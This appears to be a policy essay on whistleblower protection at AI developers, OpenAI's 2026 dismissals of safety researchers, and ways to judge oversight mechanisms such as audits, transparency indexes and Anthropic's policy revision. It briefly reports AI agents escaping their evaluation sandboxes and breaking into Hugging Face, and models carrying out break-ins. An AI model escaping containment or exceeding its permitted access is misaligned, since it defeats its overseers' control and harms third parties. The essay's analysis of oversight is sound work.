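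Retaliation against a federal employee includes dismissal, a transfer, a poor appraisal, a pay cut, a significant change of duties or a threat of any of these. Managers rarely admit to retaliating, so the rule on proof probably matters most. Employees have to show that their report was a "contributing factor" in the action against them, and they can sometimes do this by showing that the manager knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. The agency then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Employees who win can get their job back and receive lost pay, damages and legal costs.

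These rights depend on enforcement by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears the cases. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to decide appeals, so some employees waited more than five years for a ruling.

### Where private employees have less protection

A private employer in the United States can usually dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has made exceptions one industry at a time, protecting nuclear and airline workers who report safety problems and employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. No federal law makes a similar exception for workers in the AI industry.

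Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, whose general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of law to the government or to someone with authority over them. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that this law doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Until 2026, an employee who warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon had little protection unless the company was also breaking a rule, and there were few rules on such models.

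### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed it to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

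The terms mattered more at that time because OpenAI was asking for silence from the people best placed to explain what had gone wrong. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future superhuman AI, had just left, and *OpenAI Exodus* describes their departures as part of a larger pattern among the company's safety researchers.

Sam Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such a clause and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, people with most of their savings at stake had good reason to take it seriously.

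In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators, and to give up any reward for the information. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the commission in this way. To avoid this problem, employers should state in every contract that nothing in it limits reports to the government.

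### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and that ordinary whistleblower law is inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

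- **Criticism:** no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of equity for it.
- **Anonymous reports:** a way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- **Open debate:** freedom to raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
- **Last resort:** no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

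The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets the employee decide when the other routes have failed. The independent organisation in the second demand is more practical, and it became important in 2026.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about the company, but people who say their contracts stop them from giving details can't easily answer it, and all four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

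Some developers changed their rules. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes a hotline for anonymous reports and recognises the right to go to the government. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting of breaches and a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement clauses that stop people from raising safety concerns. These are good policies, but the employer interprets them, and an employee who disagrees still needs a law or contract to sue under.

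### California, Congress and the EU

California's SB 53 added whistleblower protection from January 2026. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. The EU's AI Act relies on an existing whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the act since August 2026. The table compares all three with the law for US federal employees.

| | US federal employees | California (SB 53) | Proposed federal AI act | EU |
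| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Employees, former employees and applicants | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees can report only breaches of law | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Workers, contractors, shareholders and applicants; also covers relatives at risk of retaliation |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Only catastrophic risks | Yes, if the response to the danger was inadequate | Generally no |
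| Who can receive the report | Almost anyone, with exceptions for secrets | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can deal with it | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can deal with it | The company or an authority; the public if those fail or danger is imminent |
| What the employer must prove | It would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | The same | The same | It had a legitimate reason |
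| Main remedies | Job back, lost pay, damages | Damages, court orders, legal costs | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Set by each country |

SB 53's biggest advance is that it protects employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken, though the threshold is high. A danger that might kill forty people doesn't qualify unless it could also cause more than $1 billion of damage. LawAI notes that a cyberattack can count if a model carries it out on its own, but not if a person directs it, however large it is. Employees have to make these judgments before the harm occurs, when nobody knows how many people it would affect.

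It is also unclear who counts as "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the relevant risks. The phrase could include everyone in information security or only a small safety team. Employees outside the group can still report breaches of SB 53 itself, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. They may therefore be safer reporting that the company skipped a promised test than reporting the danger the test was meant to find.

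Large developers must also let the responsible staff report anonymously inside the company. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This is one of the law's best features, because a manager can't simply ignore a complaint. Internal auditors could run the reporting channel, since Schuett already proposes them as a contact for whistleblowers.

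Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's narrow definition of who can report and its lack of proper remedies. The first criticism is stronger, because the law does provide some remedies. A court can award legal costs and block a dismissal while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. But the state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, a negligible sum for a large developer. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a protected report about such a danger may lead to no action.

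The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Employees could not sign these rights away or be forced into private arbitration before suing. However, an employee's first warning might not be protected, because a court could find that the company had not yet had a chance to respond and so had not failed to do so. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

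The AI Whistleblower Protection Act closely follows the law for federal employees in describing the danger employees may report, but it takes its procedure and rules on proof from a statute for airline workers. Republican and Democratic senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, welcomed support from 22 groups.

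### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR's outside investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

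The three published a letter on 8 October in which they denied any wrongdoing. Each also gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
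- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Koch and co-authors report her as saying that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

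Both sides agree that the three officially lost their jobs over how they handled information. They dispute whether any of it was confidential, whether the researchers had permission to share it, and whether the stated reason was the real one. The disappearing messages don't settle this, because someone leaking secrets would use them, but so do many people who value privacy. OpenAI had also let Redwood take part in the investigation, so a chat with a Redwood researcher could have been ordinary work.

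Koch and co-authors treat the dismissals as proof that developers can't police themselves. They work with AI whistleblowers professionally, so they have a reason to take the researchers' side, just as OpenAI has a reason to protect its reputation. Too little evidence is public so far to conclude that OpenAI punished the three researchers for caring about safety. But the company could have given them written reasons without revealing anything to outsiders. Most federal employees past their trial period would have received at least thirty days' written notice and a chance to reply.

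### Would the law have protected them?

The table below applies the rules to the reported acts. The first row covers the earlier warning to executives, and the last row is hypothetical. Nobody has reported that any of the three did either.

| Act | SB 53 | Proposed federal AI act | Federal employee's rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning executives about poor monitoring | Yes, if a responsible employee reasonably saw a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Probably, if the danger was specific and the company had failed to respond | Yes, if the danger was substantial and specific |
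| Telling METR about a danger | No, because METR is a private body | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the danger was substantial and specific and the information wasn't legally secret |
| Discussing AI safety with Greenblatt | No | No | Only if the messages revealed wrongdoing or such a danger |
| Opening an executive's email | No | No | No, because it isn't a disclosure |
| Taking evidence of a danger to California's attorney general | Yes, on the same conditions as the first row | Yes, on the same conditions as the first row | Yes, on the same conditions as the first row |

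Only the rules for federal employees would therefore have protected the researchers' contact with outsiders, and only if the researchers had revealed the right kind of information. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, also knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this didn't make the dismissals right.

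The three could still have a case if they had made a protected report earlier and could show that it contributed to their dismissal. Suppose Balesni had told an executive that abandoning readable reasoning would create a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information. A log showing that he sent out a confidential file would be a strong defence, unlike vague claims of lost trust.

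A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed. This is his own version of events, as thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8*. Two such disputes in three years suggest that OpenAI's rules on outside contact are unclear, or that its safety researchers don't accept them. If the rules are unclear, the company could clarify them by giving each researcher a written list of whom they may talk to and about what.

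### How often employees speak up, and what happens to them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of corporate whistleblowing, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

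These figures cover only frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected. Employees who stayed silent don't appear in the data, and they may have had even more to fear.

Money seems to affect whether employees report problems. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but 14% elsewhere. People who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and the government pays for a lot of healthcare. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides further evidence that money matters. When US states raised unemployment benefits, which reduces the income people lose when they lose a job, employees filed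 more complaints about workplace safety.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. AI laws offer no such reward, and it would be hard to add one, because there would be no penalty to share when an employee reports a danger that doesn't violate any law. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, which is less than many researchers at leading developers earn in a year.

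Back pay may not be enough compensation. Suppose a researcher earning a $400,000 salary loses the job and wins the case eighteen months later. Lost pay comes to $600,000, or $1.2 million if the law doubles it, as the federal bill would. If the researcher also lost $5 million of unvested shares, the doubled pay would cover less than a quarter of that loss. A law for AI companies should therefore explicitly require employers to restore lost equity.

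Legal protection also doesn't eliminate retaliation. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had then experienced threats or reprisals. That was about the same share as in 1992, despite stronger laws. Some may have mistaken ordinary management decisions for retaliation, but the figure is still reason to doubt that a statute would solve the problem.

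There is little comparable evidence from AI companies. The three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made colleagues "afraid to speak", but they were not neutral and no longer worked at the company. Companies could survey staff anonymously each year about whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves and why. The board should commission the survey, since employees may not trust one run by the managers they would be complaining about.

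### The employers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to restrict what their staff tell outsiders. A description of a company's infrastructure could help a foreign government steal its models, and a researcher's private phone is easier to hack than a company system. Employees often know only some of the facts and may report a problem that a colleague has already fixed. Executives may stop discussing problems openly if they expect their words to reach a journalist. If the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation, a rival could set one up to collect a developer's secrets.

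Most of these arguments are about who should receive a report. They don't justify stopping reports to the government, which can keep secrets and doesn't sell models. US law already gives people immunity if they reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Congress should extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers that don't involve a breach of law. Otherwise an employee could be protected from dismissal but still be sued over trade secrets.

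Outside evaluators are a harder case. Bullock's doubts are reasonable if employees could report to anyone, but much weaker if the recipient is an organisation that the developer has already allowed to examine its models. A law or contract could protect employees who tell such an evaluator about a danger within the scope of its assessment, if they use a secure channel that keeps a record. The company would know that its secrets had gone only to people required to protect them, and an employee falsely accused of leaking could use the record as evidence.

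## Judging whether the arrangements work

A hotline for anonymous reports may get no calls because the company has no problems, or because its employees don't trust it. An outsider can't tell which by reading the whistleblowing policy. A safety committee that has never blocked a release is just as hard to judge.

### Four questions, in order

Anyone judging an integrity mechanism should ask whether the rule exists, whether people follow it, whether it has ever changed a decision, and whether the change reduced harm. The table applies these questions to an invented rule that gives an outside evaluator four weeks with every new model before release.

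| Question | Evidence needed | For the four-week rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the rule exist? | The text, and who can change it | A published policy and a contract with the evaluator |
| Do people follow it? | Records from the time, checked by an outsider | Logs showing that the evaluator had 28 days with the model, not 9 |
| Has it changed a decision? | What management planned before, and what it did afterwards | A release planned for 1 April, a bad finding on 20 March, and a release in May with new safeguards |
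| Did the change reduce harm? | A comparison with similar cases that lacked the rule | Less misuse than of similar models that had no such review |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because each one usually takes more effort to answer than the one before. If the evaluator had the model for only nine days, there is little point in estimating how much harm four weeks of access would have prevented.

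The last question needs separate evidence because a rule can change decisions for the worse. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure changed the advice but made the guesses less accurate.

Most assessments of developers stop at the first two questions because they rely on published documents. The policy is usually public, and so are a few signs of whether the company follows it, but a release plan that a committee overturned is almost always confidential. There is a large gap even between having rules and following them. The OECD found that governments meet about twice as many of its criteria for having conflict-of-interest rules as for applying them.

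Meta's Oversight Board is a rare case where the public can see an oversight mechanism change a company's decision. Just Security reports that Meta took down a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then changed course when the board overturned the removal. It is much harder to find out whether the video then saved anyone from a scam.

### Brazil's audit lotteries

Brazil's audits of municipalities, which cut later corruption by about 8%, show what it takes to answer the question about harm. Between 2003 and February 2015, the federal government chose 1,949 municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal money 2,241 times. For each audit, ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two checking accounts and visiting building sites, schools and other public services. In one municipality, they found a school that had received no lunches for a year, although the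 money for them had arrived. The auditors' reports were published online and sent to prosecutors, the police and the courts.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities facing their first audit, all drawn in the lottery between 2006 and 2013. Because chance had decided which group each municipality was in, the two groups should have been alike in other ways, and they were on nearly all of the 15 characteristics the economists checked. The auditors counted irregularities in both groups by the same methods.

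This comparison produced the 8% estimate. Where local media could report the news, having one more audited neighbour also reduced a municipality's own corruption by 7.5%. Including this spillover, Avis and colleagues estimated the total reduction at about R$567,000 a year per municipality, or just under 4% of the average municipality's federal funding.

The audits could have worked by helping voters remove corrupt mayors, or by making mayors afraid of losing the next election or of facing legal action. The evidence mostly supports fear of legal action. A past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%, and the economists' model attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to the expected legal consequences. The 72% is less certain than the 8% because it depends on assumptions about how mayors and voters behave. The economists also tested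 whether mayors had learned to hide corruption or had received less federal money to steal, and found no support for either explanation.

In simulations, a 10% increase in legal costs reduced corruption by about 9.8%, while telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits reduced it by much less. A developer that publishes its audit findings but attaches no consequences to them should therefore probably expect a modest effect.

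Another reason for caution is that the audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork or poorly stored medical supplies. Many of the failures at AI developers look more like mismanagement than corruption. For example, OpenAI didn't monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. An audit may well deter an executive from hiding a bad test result, but fear of punishment won't stop someone from sincerely misjudging a risk. Preventing those mistakes takes better tests and people with the expertise to challenge the judgement.

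### Scoring developers on transparency

Nobody has run a comparable study of AI developers. The assessments that cover several companies mostly score what those companies publish.

The most detailed assessment is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The last group includes whistleblower protection and oversight.

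For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

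The average score for all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers scored only what was already public, but in 2024 they invited companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Changes in method may also explain part of the fall, because the 2025 edition added many new indicators and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

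The newcomers don't account for all of the decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell 29 points, OpenAI's 14, Google's 6 and Anthropic's 5. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend a good deal on effort. This is fine when the effort produces new disclosures, but a company could also raise its score by assigning someone to learn what the scorers want, without changing how it makes decisions. The index also measures disclosure, so a point for whistleblower protection doesn't show how the company treats employees who report problems.

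The index team handled one of its own conflicts of interest reasonably well. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He left the project, and a colleague reviewed his work.

### Grading developers on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what such an assessment should cover, but relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

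| Company | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

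The index's letter grades can make a small change look large or hide a large one. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic got a C+ in both editions, although it dropped the central promise of its safety policy between them. The index recommends that the company reverse that decision.

The experts could weigh the indicators within each area however they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven agreed. Some indicators also measure cooperation or opinion more than safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe.

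A more serious weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say and, as it acknowledges, has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of evaluations. Within weeks of the cut-off date, OpenAI's agents had escaped from its training and security evaluations and broken into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't discredit the ranking, and OpenAI's grade in that area was only a C+. But a long list of tests is apparently not good evidence that a company runs them safely.

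The Future of Life Institute also publishes advice on how each company can raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Several companies could start by publishing a safety framework. That would be a real improvement if they followed it, but their grades may rise as soon as they publish it.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Some indicators in the safety index measure whether companies have kept voluntary promises, including those made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, scored sixteen companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

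The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But the study scored only public information, so a company with a zero could have poor security, or good security that it keeps confidential to avoid helping thieves.

Outside scorers may soon have even less evidence to use. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers thirteen organisations, notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure in private. This will give regulators more information, but it won't add to the public documents that outside indexes rely on. Regulators can see evidence that has to stay confidential, so they could help by publishing a yearly tally of which promises each company had kept.

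### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good policy to test the four questions on, because the old and new versions are both public and the company has explained the change.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2025 version, the last before v3.0, kept the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. It also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless tests showed that it was far enough below.

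The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February, a day earlier than Just Security dates it.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main commitment | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans whatever rivals do, with stricter measures only recommended for the whole industry |
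| When AI greatly speeds up AI research | At minimum, security that can stop thieves backed by a state | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and better testing, with security against states as an industry recommendation |
| Future safeguards | Defined before the company trains or deploys a model that needs them | Public goals that "are not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Key materials from safety evaluations | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

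Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security was "currently not possible". In the new policy, it also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

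These are serious reasons, but the third wasn't new. Anthropic says that when it wrote the original policy, it recognised that it probably couldn't achieve the later safeguards alone and hoped governments would be helping by then. A company that can keep a promise only with a government's help should write that condition into the promise. In Anthropic's defence, it published the change and its reasons before it reached the highest levels. It also chose not to define the strictest safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

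Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could therefore comment on changes but not veto them. There is no public sign that any director or trustee objected, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention either body's views. The trust's power to elect directors would have given it some influence if it had wanted to object.

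The answers to the four questions are mixed here. The unconditional promise no longer exists, but Anthropic still has a duty to publish risk reports. It has published some, although METR found fault with two of them. Anthropic says the old policy also changed at least one decision. To comply with it, the company developed filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated these and other safeguards in May 2025. Nobody knows how many attacks the filters have prevented, if any.

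The revision may have mattered by November 2026, nine months later, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised security against state-backed thieves for this kind of situation, at a very similar threshold. In version 3.0, it only recommends this security to the industry as a whole. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions word the threshold differently and Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

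The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

### Why evidence of cause and effect is scarce

There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of municipalities in Brazil, so chance can more easily hide a rule's effect. Suppose that a developer without a certain rule has a serious incident once every five years on average, and that the rule halves the risk. If three developers adopt it and three don't, we would expect three incidents over five years in the group without the rule and one or two in the group with it. But there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the group with the rule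 would have at least as many incidents as the other, and an honest observer could then easily conclude that a good rule was useless.

The comparison would also be unfair, since developers choose their own rules and the ones that choose strict rules probably differ in other ways. Developers copy each other too. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, which left few leading developers to compare with. Brazil's municipalities also influenced their neighbours, but there were enough of them for economists to measure the effect.

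Better oversight can also make a company look worse. Anthropic found its models' break-ins because it searched its records, and a developer that never searched would have had none to report. In Brazil, the same auditors looked equally hard at both groups, which avoided this problem. The Gujarat trial avoided it by taking its own pollution measurements.

AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

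Evidence is thin even in older industries. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems in fields like aviation, finance and nuclear cyber security. They found that governments do more of the auditing themselves when the potential harm to outsiders is large, the risks are uncertain, and the information is sensitive or expensive to verify. But they assumed that an audit system is effective when its auditors suit the job, and didn't measure whether the audits worked.

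A developer could get better evidence by studying smaller, more frequent events. For example, if it runs 400 security evaluations a year, it could pick half at random and have someone independent check their isolation before they start. If agents reached systems they shouldn't have in 4 of the checked runs and 20 of the others, the check would be worth doing. For the comparison to be fair, somebody would have to look equally hard for escapes in both halves. The result wouldn't prove that the check prevents catastrophes, but it would be far better evidence than a policy document.

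### Signs that a mechanism is working

Until such studies exist, an assessor has to rely on signs that a mechanism is constraining the people it should, and most of these signs are fairly easy to fake.

| Sign | A convincing case | A way to fake it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded vetoes | The overseers publish the date and type of risk, and records show that management had planned to go ahead | Block a release that was already running late |
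| Published dissent | A named director or evaluator explains why they disagreed with an important decision | Disagree in public about minor wording |
| Closed recommendations | An outsider confirms that the company made the change | Recommend only what management already planned |
| Costs | The company loses time or revenue because it followed the rule | Blame the rule for a delay with another cause |
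| Reports from staff | Employees report serious problems, keep their jobs and learn what happened next | Count trivial complaints |
| Durability | The rule survives the first time it becomes expensive | Write a rule so loose that it never becomes expensive |

Some of these signs already exist. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that there were two formal requests for delay, though OpenAI doesn't publish the committee's decisions. METR disclosed that members of its team disagreed about how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Just Security, a committee at Meta's Oversight Board tracks how Meta responds to recommendations and publishes an assessment. A frontier developer's board could do the same within a few months.

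Closed recommendations need the most careful reading. A recommendation that management has only accepted shouldn't count as closed, because it may never be carried out, just as the potential savings that US inspectors general report may never be realized.

If the overseers never veto a release, management may be ignoring them, or it may respect them so much that it drops risky plans before they ask. An assessor with access to internal records can tell the difference by comparing the first draft of each release plan with the version that reached the overseers. If the plans became safer between drafts and the staff who wrote them cite the overseers as the reason, the oversight is working. A developer should therefore keep those drafts from the start, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them after an accident.
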